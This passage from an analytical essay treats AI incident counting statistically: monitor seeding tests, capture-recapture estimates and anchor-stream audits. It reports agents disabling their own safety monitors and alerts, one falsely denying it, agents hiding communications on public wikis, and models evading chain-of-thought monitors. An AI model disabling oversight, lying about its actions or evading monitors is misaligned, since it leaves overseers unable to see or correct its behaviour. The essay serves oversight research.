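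None of these figures is an end-to-end detection rate, because a flag is only the first step. In February, Anthropic's monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week. A researcher read summaries of the flags that remained after filtering, and read about 20 transcripts in full. Anthropic had tested the monitor but not the filter, so the 91% measures what share of synthetic attacks the monitor would flag, but not what share a person would see.

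The filter in the April assessment discards 95% of the flags it receives. If it discarded flags at random, even a monitor that flagged every attack would have an end-to-end detection rate of at most 5%.

GovAI says Anthropic doesn't report how often synthetic attacks make it through the whole pipeline to researchers. The April assessment contains one small exception, in which Anthropic planted the five transcripts from the internal exercise in a day's traffic and the pipeline brought four of them to the researchers' attention. The filter clearly does much better than chance, but four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic didn't run this test for flags from the output-only monitor, and it regularly changes its filters without measuring how many attacks the new version misses.

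The same pipeline also failed to escalate two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focuses on behavior that could lead to catastrophe. That priority is reasonable for Anthropic, but an analyst who counts every violation of a user's intentions also needs a detection probability for ordinary mistakes, which seeds that imitate sabotage can't provide.

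This uncertainty affects any rate the pipeline produces. Anthropic says the pipeline found Mythos Preview being dishonest about reckless actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of outputs, or fewer than 2 in a million. Dividing by the 80% from the planting test raises that upper limit to 2.5 in a million, and dividing by 28% raises it to about 7. Both adjusted figures assume that such behavior is as easy to catch as the five planted transcripts, which is doubtful when the behavior itself makes detection harder.

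GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they might face.

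The three shares are most of what an outsider needs to fill in a loss table. If a company monitored 90% of outputs, sent 80% of synthetic attacks to reviewers, and its reviewers escalated 75% of those, its detection probability would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. The outsider could use the time lag to decide how long to wait before treating a month's count as complete. But GovAI notes that the shares based on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones, so the calculation depends on the last recommendation.

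### Testing monitors on incidents that really happened

A company can test its monitors on past incidents instead of invented ones. Anthropic did this with the three intrusions it had disclosed in July 2026. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. The cybersecurity classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three intrusions, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two.

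Anthropic also tested new offline monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught two of the incidents but missed Mythos 5's malware upload because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

Typical synthetic attacks would probably not have exposed this weakness. Anthropic had generated the synthetic outputs for the April test by asking a model to play a misaligned character, and a character who plots openly tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. Mythos 5 instead argued that its actions were harmless. A monitor could catch every transcript of open plotting and still accept that argument.

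Real incidents make good test cases, but there are very few of them. A result of two out of three is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic also had the advantage of knowing about these incidents beforehand, as it did in its large search of transcripts. The test covered whether the systems would have flagged or blocked the behavior, but not whether a busy reviewer would have understood an offline flag. OpenAI missed the activity behind the Hugging Face break-in at that review step.

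### Are planted failures like real ones?

The main objection to seeding, as Cameron notes, is that the share of seeds found measures the effectiveness of testing only if the seeds are representative of real faults. In software, seeded faults are usually small edits, such as swapping one variable for another, while a real fault may come from a programmer who misunderstood what the program was for. A test team could find every seeded fault and still miss all the faults caused by such misunderstandings.

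Anthropic's April results may show the same problem. When the company let its monitor reason before answering, the monitor went from flagging 92% of synthetic transcripts to 100%, but from six of seven real transcripts to five. Seven transcripts are too few to show that the monitor got worse at real cases, but anyone who looked only at the synthetic score would have concluded that it no longer missed anything.

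Detection also varies greatly with the type of misbehavior. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 AI models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehavior, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. The share they missed ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Proprietary models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively few, and most of the open models missed many more. Models that missed fewer examples tended to raise more false alarms.

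These monitors were mostly inexpensive models, and large developers now use stronger ones. (Anthropic's monitors run on Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, according to rud.is.) The miss rates therefore shouldn't go into anyone's loss table, but the pattern across types of failure is useful. The monitors were best at catching harmful answers and insecure code, and they often missed answers swayed by a misleading hint in the prompt. Detection of specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, fell in between and varied widely between monitors. A company that planted mostly insecure code could measure a high detection probability and then wrongly apply it to agents that mostly cheat on tests.

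Training a monitor on planted failures can make it worse at catching other kinds of misbehavior. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose to 86%. After training on every category at once, it still missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. A company should therefore measure detection with different planted failures from those it uses to improve the monitor. Even then, a good score may apply only to misbehavior similar to the planted failures.

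Another reason seeds tend to be too easy is that the person planting them has to be sure each one really is misbehavior. Yang and colleagues kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on it and they could construct a clear harmless counterpart. These criteria sensibly keep doubtful answers out of the test, but they also remove the ambiguous cases, which are probably the ones monitors and reviewers most often get wrong.

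Planted failures can also be too hard to detect. When an outside tester tried to defeat Anthropic's monitor, detection rates ranged from near zero to near 100%, depending on the attack. A company that planted only the most successful attacks would measure a very low detection probability and greatly overestimate its total number of incidents, unless its agents behaved like a determined attacker.

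One remedy is to build seeds from real sessions, because they contain the clutter of real work that invented transcripts often lack. For its February report, Anthropic took five real transcripts that offered good opportunities for harm and edited an attack into each, without adjusting the edits to get past the monitor.

A company can also recreate an incident as a simulated task and run it many times. Anthropic did this for the Mythos 5 case, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. A hundred runs would supply dozens of new transcripts like the one the offline monitor missed. Anthropic is cautious about how far behavior in a simulation applies to the real world, and the approach works only for incidents that somebody has already found.

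Varying the difficulty of the seeds helps to show how much the estimate depends on which seeds are chosen. In the example, the monitor and reviewers caught 90% of blatant seeds and 15% of subtle ones. If the company doesn't trust its reviewers to sort real incidents into those classes, it can divide the 36 by each detection rate, which gives totals of 40 and 240. It already knows of 42 incidents, so the range is 42 to 240. This is much wider than 54 to 68, but it better reflects the uncertainty, and it includes the audit's 186.

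The audit is the best check, because it finds real incidents that the monitor missed. When the two methods disagree about the total, the audit deserves more weight, provided its auditors are reliable. The three incidents it found in the example are also good models for the next set of seeds.

Seeding is better than an audit for detecting changes in the monitor. If the company planted the same 200 seeds after an update and the monitor caught 45% instead of 60%, the drop would be about three standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. If an audit found three incidents before the update and five after, the difference would be almost no evidence that the monitor had changed.

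## Estimating the total from overlapping lists of incidents

A company may be able to use its existing records to estimate how many incidents it missed. In the invented example, the monitor and its reviewers confirmed 36 incidents, users reported 14, and eight were on both lists. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between such lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither.

Biologists developed the method to count animals. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch are marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. For incidents, the monitor's list is the first catch and the users' reports are the later one.

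### From an overlap of eight to a total of 63

Of the 14 incidents that users reported, the monitor and reviewers had caught eight, or 57%. If they also caught 57% of the incidents that users didn't report, their 36 incidents are 57% of a total of 63. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of incidents on both, the calculation is:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 36 × 14 / 8 = 63

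This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The two lists contain 42 distinct incidents, so the formula implies that another 21 are on neither list.

The formula tends to give totals that are too high when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when the overlap is zero. In 1951, the statistician Douglas Chapman published a version that avoids most of this problem by adding one to each count:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 37 × 15 / 9 − 1 ≈ 61

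The standard deviation of this estimate is about 11. A 95% interval that accounts for the 42 known incidents runs from about 49 to 95.

An estimate of 61 is close to the 60 from planting failures, but only a third of the audit's 186. Like the 60, it is hard to reconcile with the three incidents the audit found. The agreement with the planted failures does little to support either estimate, because both methods give totals that are too low when the cases they rely on are easier to catch than most incidents.

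### What the formula assumes about the lists

Both lists have to cover the same fixed set of incidents, which statisticians call a *closed population*. Suppose half of the users' reports date from before the company switched its monitor on. Those reports can't match anything on the monitor's list, so including them makes the estimate twice as high as it should be. The estimate also excludes incidents that could not have reached either list, such as those on an unlogged platform with no reporting form.

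The analyst also has to match incidents across the lists correctly. If two of the eight matches in the example went unrecognised, the overlap would be six and the estimate would rise from 63 to 84. One false match would instead lower it from 63 to 56. Matching is easy when both lists record the session ID, but a user may only write that an agent "broke the database last week". Both lists must also use the same definition of an incident and the same rule for counting several incidents in one session.

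The formula also assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that an incident's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. If staff see the monitor's flag and warn the customer, who then files a complaint, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. The overlap can also shrink, raising the estimate, when staff repair the damage before the customer notices. If they had done so for four of the eight shared incidents, users would have reported ten incidents instead of 14, four of them on both lists, and the estimate would have been 36 × 10 / 4 = 90.

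Finally, at least one of the lists must be equally likely to include any incident. If users were equally likely to report any incident, it wouldn't matter that the monitor was better at catching some kinds than others. The users' reports would be a fair sample of all incidents, so the share of them that the monitor caught would be a good estimate of the share it caught overall. The formula goes wrong when both lists are more likely to include some incidents than others, especially if those are the same incidents for both lists.

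In *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992), Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to software design reviews, which come closer to meeting these assumptions. Several engineers read the same document separately before they meet. If one finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The engineers know of 25 distinct faults, so about five remain undetected. The document doesn't change between readings, everyone reads all of it, and each fault has a location that makes it easy to match across lists.

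Even then, some faults are harder to spot than others. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand and colleagues compared such estimates with the results of real inspections. With too few inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. An AI company could copy this design by having two reviewers check the same sessions without discussing them. That would fit the models' assumptions better than comparing a monitor with users' complaints, but both reviewers could still miss the same subtle incidents.

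### When both lists favor obvious incidents

An agent that deletes a database table in plain view is likely to trigger the monitor and annoy the user. An agent that quietly invents a figure may do neither. Suppose that 180 incidents happened, 30 obvious and 150 subtle, and that within each class the two lists are independent. On average, the lists would look like this:

| | Incidents | Caught by monitor and reviewers | Reported by users | On both lists |
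|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 27 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Subtle | 150 | 9 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 180 | 36 | 14 | 8.4 |

The totals nearly match what the company observed, but the formula gives 36 × 14 / 8.4 = 60, a third of the true number. The overlap is large because most incidents on each list come from the same small class. Under the formula, this overlap implies that the monitor catches more than half of all incidents, but it actually catches 90% of the obvious ones and 6% of the subtle ones.

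Applying the formula to each class separately, with the average overlaps, gives the correct totals of 30 obvious incidents (27 × 9 / 8.1) and 150 subtle ones (9 × 5 / 0.3). But the actual overlap has to be a whole number, and about three times in four the lists would have no subtle incident in common. Chapman's version of the formula would then estimate 59 subtle incidents, well under half of the true 150. Separate estimates therefore help, but they can't make up for a class whose incidents rarely appear on both lists.

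An analyst can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. The lists supply three counts: 28 incidents that only the monitor and reviewers caught, six that only users reported, and eight on both lists. The analyst needs all three counts to estimate three unknowns, the total and the share of it on each list, so no data are left to test for independence.

An analyst can still ask how strong the dependence would have to be to change the conclusion. The usual measure is an odds ratio. Among incidents the monitor and reviewers caught, users reported eight and left 28 unreported, so the odds of a report were 8 to 28. Among those they missed, the odds were 6 to some unknown number. Independence means that the two odds are equal, which makes the unknown number 21. If the odds were twice as high for the incidents they caught, it would be 42, and so on:

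| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 52.5 |
| 1 (independent) | 21 | 63 |
| 2 | 42 | 84 |
| 5 | 105 | 147 |
| 7 | 147 | 189 |
| 12 | 252 | 294 |

An odds ratio of about 7 would make the estimate from the lists match the audit, and one of about 12 would give the 300 incidents predicted from the laboratory rate. The two-class example has an odds ratio of about 7.5, so a value of that size doesn't require unusual conditions. A company without an audit should report a range of totals from a table like this one and explain which odds ratios it finds plausible.

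### What a third list adds

A company might also have a third list, from its customers' security teams or from a different monitor. Three lists give seven counts, because an incident can be on any one list, on any two, or on all three. Analysts usually fit a *log-linear model*, which describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. The model has a term for the reach of each list, and can have another for each pair of lists that overlap more or less than chance would produce.

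If a model includes all three pairs, it uses up the seven counts, and the number of incidents on no list follows from a formula:

missing = (on all three × only on A × only on B × only on C) / (only on A and B × only on A and C × only on B and C)

With three lists, the estimate can allow for a monitor and users both being more likely to catch obvious incidents. Instead of assuming that the lists are independent, it makes the weaker assumption that any two lists are just as dependent among incidents on the third list as among incidents that aren't on it. The seven counts, one for each combination of lists an incident can appear on, can't be used to test this assumption.

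Unequal detectability remains a problem however many incidents there are. Suppose 5,000 incidents happen, enough that chance plays almost no part. Each of three lists has a 30% chance of including any one of 3,500 harder-to-detect incidents and a 70% chance of including any one of the other 1,500. On average, each list contains 609 incidents found on no other list, each pair of lists shares 441 that are missing from the third, and 609 are on all three. That makes 3,759 known incidents.

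Now suppose 7,000 incidents happen instead. Each list has a 10% chance of including any one of 4,200 harder incidents and a 60% chance for the other 2,800. The expected counts are again 609, 441 and 609. An analyst who has only the lists could arrive at any of these totals:

| How the analyst explains the counts | Total |
|---|---|
| The lists are independent and all incidents are equally easy to catch | 4,373 |
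| Two classes, with chances of 30% and 70% | 5,000 |
| A log-linear model with dependence between each pair of lists | 5,363 |
| Two classes, with chances of 10% and 60% | 7,000 |

The model with independent lists predicts that only about 484 incidents would be on all three lists, so the analyst can reject it. The other three models match every count exactly, so no test on these lists can distinguish between them.

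William Link showed in *Nonidentifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (2003) that when some animals are harder to catch than others, different assumptions about how the difficulty varies can predict the same data but imply very different population sizes. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this, and neither does choosing the model that fits best. An interval calculated from one such model doesn't account for the possibility that a different model is correct.

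The statistician Anne Chao found a way to get a minimum without knowing how detectability varies. Incidents that are hard to catch tend to be on one list if they are on any, so a large number of incidents on only one list suggests that many are on none. With f₁ for the number of incidents on exactly one list and f₂ for the number on exactly two, the bound for three lists is:

missing ≥ f₁² / (3 × f₂)

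In the example, f₁ is 1,827 and f₂ is 1,323, so at least 841 incidents are missing and the total is at least 4,600. This lower bound on the total is correct whether the true number is 5,000 or 7,000.

The bound assumes that any given incident has the same, independent chance of being on each list, so it can fail when one list is much longer than the others. For two lists, the divisor is 4 instead of 3, and the company's lists of 36 and 14 incidents would give a minimum total of 78. But if the lists were independent and all incidents were equally easy to catch, the true total would be about 63, which is below that minimum.

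### Migrant deaths in the Central Mediterranean

Zens and Sigman (2026) faced most of these problems at once in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, a study of deaths at sea. They started from 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. The records came from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, which notes the sources that reported each incident.

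Zens and Sigman sorted the sources into four lists. The UN and other international organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, charities and other non-governmental groups 17%, and governments 11%. These lists aren't independent, because a newspaper may repeat a coast guard's press release. Until 2017, the project relied mainly on the media and on reports from the organisation's staff in Italy, but later it drew more on charities and on staff in Libya.

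The model sorts incidents into classes by how likely each list is to include them, and lets the proportion of incidents in each class vary over time. It also estimates how many people died in incidents that no source reported. The 95% interval for the number of incidents is 2,170 to 2,952, so the project had recorded between 53% and 72% of them. The 95% interval for deaths is 31,922 to 41,413, so the project had recorded between 62% and 81% of those.

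The records are more complete for deaths than for incidents because sources were more likely to report large incidents. At the midpoints of the two intervals, the missing incidents averaged about 11 deaths, compared with 16.5 for the recorded ones. An AI company whose lists favor severe incidents could find the same pattern. It would miss a larger share of the incidents than of the harm, so applying a single multiplier to both would be wrong.

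The project's staff compiled all the data in this study. If they learned of a shipwreck from the UN, they might not have recorded that a newspaper covered it too. Missing source labels reduce the apparent overlap between lists, which tends to make the estimated total too high. Zens and Sigman assume that staff captured at least one report of each type where one existed, and they suggest auditing individual incidents in future work. They also repeated the analysis with three lists and with five to check how much their grouping of sources affected the results.

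Public databases of AI incidents have a similar structure, because people compile them from news reports, company statements and social media. An analyst could sort those sources into lists too, but would need to know that the database's editors had looked for every type of source. If the editors stopped searching once they had one good report, a small overlap between the lists would reflect that practice more than the number of missing incidents.

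### Making one list a random sample

A company can avoid most of these assumptions if it controls how one of the lists is made. Robert Lyles and colleagues describe this "anchor stream" design for disease surveillance in *Using Capture-Recapture Methodology to Enhance Precision of Representative Sampling-Based Case Count Estimates* (2022). The first list can come from any source, however selective. Investigators then make the second list, the anchor stream, from a random sample of the whole population, drawn without regard to who is on the first.

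Random selection makes the lists independent and gives every incident the same chance of being in the sample. The investigators also know that chance, because they chose it, so they don't have to estimate it from the overlap. They take the first list as it is and scale up only what the random sample adds:

estimated total = incidents on the first list + (incidents found only by the random sample / share sampled)

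For the company in the example, this is 36 + 3 / 0.02 = 186, the same calculation as in the audit. Knowing the share sampled is important here. If the company had drawn its 2% sample from all sessions, flagged or not, the sample would have contained on average fewer than one of the 36 confirmed incidents, which is too small an overlap for the Lincoln–Petersen formula to be useful.

The design also works in the two-class example, where comparing the monitor with users gave an estimate of 60 incidents when the true total was 180. The monitor and reviewers caught 36 incidents and missed 144, of which three were obvious and 141 subtle. A random 2% sample would contain 2.88 of the missed incidents on average, so the average estimate would be 36 + 2.88 / 0.02 = 180.

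But the anchor stream depends on how well auditors recognise incidents in the sample. If they recognised all of the obvious incidents but only half of the subtle ones, the average estimate would fall to about 110, because subtle incidents would again be less likely to appear on both lists, even though the company had drawn the sessions at random.

### Why OpenAI's monitor can't be assumed to catch everything

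As of October 2026, no published study appears to apply capture-recapture to AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues declined to estimate undisclosed events from the duplicate reports in their registry. OpenAI has reported that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything that employees had escalated on their own, and this overlap could be used for such an estimate.

In the formula, this means that the overlap m equals n₂, the number of employee reports. The two cancel, so the estimated total equals the number of incidents on the monitor's list. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that the monitor missed nothing, whether employees reported five cases or 500.

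A monitor can flag every incident that employees reported by chance, even if it misses many others. If employees had reported five incidents at random, a monitor that catches only 55% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of flagging all five. With 50 such reports, a perfect score would rule out catch rates below about 94% at the same 5% level. The result should therefore be given with the number of reports.

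Dependence matters more, since employees' reports aren't a random sample. As GovAI points out, outsiders learn little from the result if employees catch only obvious misbehavior. Suppose 50 obvious incidents and 450 subtle ones happen, and the monitor catches all of the obvious ones and a tenth of the subtle ones, so its list has 95 incidents. If employees report 20 obvious ones, all 20 are on the monitor's list, no matter how many subtle incidents the monitor missed. The estimate is 95 × 20 / 20 = 95, when the true total is 500.

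Employee reports can also match flags more easily than they can match confirmed incidents. A monitor that flagged every session would match every report. To use the formula, OpenAI would have to count only the flags that reviewers confirmed, and check how many of the employees' cases were among them. The monitor's agreement with employees would be more informative if the employees had examined randomly chosen sessions without knowing which ones it had flagged.

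### Counting the websites OpenAI's agents used

After researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, several people searched for other sites the agents had used. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* describes findings from six investigators or groups. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. Sydney Von Arx's group, which had found the German wiki, had credible evidence for 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found at least ten, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*.

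Most of the investigators identified a shared core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. If Yoon's 18 sites and Von Arx's 23 were comparable lists, the estimated total would depend entirely on how many sites they had in common:

| Sites on both lists | Distinct sites found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 | 69 |
| 12 | 29 | about 35 |
| 15 | 26 | about 28 |
| 18 | 23 | 23 |

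If the two lists shared 18 sites, Von Arx's list would appear complete, but if they shared six, about half of the sites would still be undiscovered. The news reports give the counts and name some of the shared sites, but they don't give the overlap between these two lists. Three of the six investigators had shared their findings only privately with Reuters. So the estimate can't be made from the published counts.

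Even if the overlap were known, the estimated total would probably be too low, because the investigators used the same clues. Many searched other sites for text, usernames or obscure research questions from the German wiki. Inc. Russia reports that DeGraff, for example, matched document numbers, codes and links from the wiki's published edits to other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the first team's data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same identifying details, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

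These are sensible ways to find sites, but they all favor sites visibly connected to the German wiki. If another group of agents had worked on different questions and never used that wiki, all six investigators could have missed that group's sites. The overlap between the investigators' lists would be the same as if those sites didn't exist.

The way investigators found the German wiki may also have influenced which sites they found later. They had asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of software would let an agent write to a site with a type of web request normally used only to read pages. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model's suggestions included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis, and that a follow-up question led to the German site's software. Anyone who continued in this direction would find more old wikis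 and could overlook types of site the model hadn't suggested.

Some sites also keep better records than others. According to the first team's report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the German wiki saves all edits over 64 characters, while another site saves only those over 100. A few deleted pages cannot be recovered. If a site kept no history and its owner had removed the agents' posts, nobody could find it by searching for those posts. Such sites cannot appear on any list, so no capture-recapture model can estimate their number.

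Other errors could make the total too high. Axios reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, but that most finds were only a handful of posts and much of the activity lacked independent confirmation. A site that one investigator included by mistake is unlikely to be on anybody else's list. Suppose Yoon and Von Arx had 12 sites in common, and four of the other sites on each list were mistakes. Removing the mistakes would lower the estimate from about 35 to about 22.

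The investigators may also have counted different things. Yoon counted previously undisclosed sites, which excludes the German wiki, whereas Von Arx's 23 may include it. DeGraff noticed the same codes on several other wikis hosted on the German wiki's server, which one person could count as a single site and another as several. The period covered also matters, because a list restricted to the original report's period can't contain sites that the agents used only at other times. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, quotes a member of the first team as saying that the new findings pointed to activity both before and after that period.

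Even a reliable estimate of the number of sites wouldn't give the number of incidents. Agents made about 17,000 edits on the German wiki and nearly 30 on a high-school chemistry wiki, but each counts as one site. If most undiscovered sites are like the chemistry wiki, they could double the number of sites while adding very few edits.

An investigator could estimate the total with an anchor stream. The investigator would draw wikis at random from a directory of public wikis that run the same kind of software, and search each one's history whether or not it had a known link to the German wiki. If three of 200 wikis drawn from a directory of 2,000 had posts by the agents, the estimate would be 30 wikis. It would cover only wikis in that directory that keep their history, and with three finds it would be very uncertain, but it wouldn't depend on the clues that all the other searches shared.

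OpenAI is in a much better position, because its records should show which outside addresses its agents contacted. In September it told Reuters that a broader review was under way and had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face break-in. It did not directly answer questions about how many sites its agents had used.

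## Treating misbehavior that avoids notice

OpenAI's records can show how many sites its agents used only if the agents left those records intact. Audits, planted failures and overlapping lists have a similar weakness. They estimate how often incidents are detected only for incidents that somebody could recognise, so their estimates leave out any class of incidents that every method misses.

Suppose another 186 incidents happened in the invented example, in sessions that look clean to the monitor, the auditors and the users. The monitor and reviewers would still have confirmed 36 incidents, users would still have reported 14, and the audit would still have found three. None of the planted failures would have resembled the hidden incidents. All the estimates would be unchanged, and the audit's estimate of 186 would be half the true total.

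A *concealed incident* is one in which the system's own behavior lowers the chance of detection, intentionally or not. The detection probability p already varies between incidents, but with concealment it also depends on the model. A new model can therefore change both how often incidents happen and what share of them the company catches. Replanting old seeds would not reveal a change in the share caught, because those transcripts show how the old model behaved.

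### Hiding on purpose, by accident, or through bad reasoning

Sometimes an agent tries to avoid detection, like the agents on the German wiki that exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors. An agent can also remove a safeguard while finishing a task, because the safeguard is in the way or an instruction seems to call for it. In other cases the log is complete, but the model's written reasoning misdescribes what it was doing.

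The size of the correction depends on why agents leave monitoring switched off. Suppose they do so in 2% of sessions. If their reasons are unrelated to misbehavior, those sessions contain about 2% of the incidents, and dividing the observed count by 0.98 corrects for the loss. If they do so mainly when they are about to break a rule, those sessions could contain most of the incidents, since 2% in the example is 20,000 sessions.

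Anthropic's intrusions show how a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, can mislead. In July 2026 the company called the intrusions closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly described the real Internet as a simulation in its chain of thought. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

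Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the tool results the model had received during its incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at various points to ask whether the model's actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

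Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and found no attempt to hide what it had done. But the reasoning persuaded one of the company's monitors, so the incident was concealed in the sense used here. It could have persuaded an auditor too. Auditors can reduce this risk by judging an agent's actions before reading its explanation. This will produce more false alarms because some odd-looking actions have innocent explanations. A second reviewer should therefore check the doubtful cases.

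### METR's catalogue and OpenAI's October disclosure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each of its 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what steps it took to avoid detection (deception). In 25 cases, the agent did both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

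The five cases show that whether misbehavior is hidden depends on who is looking for it. A count based on users' complaints would probably have missed them, but a monitor that read the full transcript had a good chance of catching them.

These figures aren't rates because of how the cases were chosen. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions it had found. Another 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Deception appeared in 25 of the 44 cases, but that doesn't mean 57% of all incidents involve it.

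The count of zero is even harder to interpret. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence, the company would have had nothing to report for METR to catalogue. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes the first, from 3 October. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it treated this instruction as a reason to switch off alerts meant for the security team. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also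 seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

Each case is one incident, but each could have hidden many others. While the alerts were off, the security team was less likely to learn of any other misbehavior that the alerts covered. If the second program had gone into use without its monitor, the company would have had to rely on users and audits to catch any problems. The false denial also gave the programmer less reason to check.

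The agents may have been overzealous in following instructions, which OpenAI calls a possible case of "benign" over-persistence, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The instructions support the innocent explanation, but the agents' earlier thinking about the safeguards counts somewhat against it, as does the fact that one of them lied or was badly mistaken afterwards.

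Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI is still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The company says it doesn't "yet have a satisfying explanation". A useful test would give agents many similar coding tasks and compare how often they remove a monitor with how often they remove another component the task doesn't need. Similar rates would suggest carelessness, and a higher rate for monitors would suggest evasion.

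Either way, METR's finding that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor no longer holds for all known cases. OpenAI found and published both cases within 17 days, so its other checks caught what these agents did, but this doesn't show how many other agents those checks missed.

### Would a model reveal its plan in its reasoning?

If a model has to plan its concealment in writing, a monitor that reads the plan can catch it. After OpenAI described its internal monitoring in March 2026, critics publicly asked how the company had tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher replied that a model would have to come up with such an attack by itself. The researcher said current models seemed easy to monitor and unable to control their reasoning, so in the near term the monitors should catch a model planning one. The researcher added that testing the monitor against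 deliberate evasion was a high priority.

Another critic asked why a model that was really scheming would report a copy of itself. OpenAI replied that it also used other monitors, including older models, and that the misbehavior it saw came mostly from an obsession with completing the task.

Evidence supported the OpenAI researcher's argument. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with a secret side task frequently revealed it in their reasoning, and others in which models evaded a monitor only when given detailed strategies or repeated attempts. But in the paper's own tests, monitoring was less reliable when something influenced a model without an explicit instruction. Explicit instructions tend to show up in the reasoning, where a monitor can find them, so a company that makes its seeds by instructing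 a model to misbehave may overestimate its detection probability.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that readable reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behavior. Haskins and colleagues trained a model to act as a customer-support agent that hid known product defects. They then trained it on documents describing a monitor that looked for such concealment in its reasoning. The model continued to hide defects, but the monitor caught it much less often.

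*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduced this experiment with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The monitor was right about 75.4% of all runs but caught only 39.5% of the deceptive ones. The first figure includes honest answers that the monitor correctly passed, so only the second is a detection probability. If the company in the example had a monitor like this, dividing its 36 confirmed incidents by the wrong figure would give an estimate of 48 incidents instead of 91. The researchers set out to produce concealment, so 39.5% isn't an estimate for ordinary agents. But the experiment shows that a model can become harder to catch after training on information about how people monitor it.

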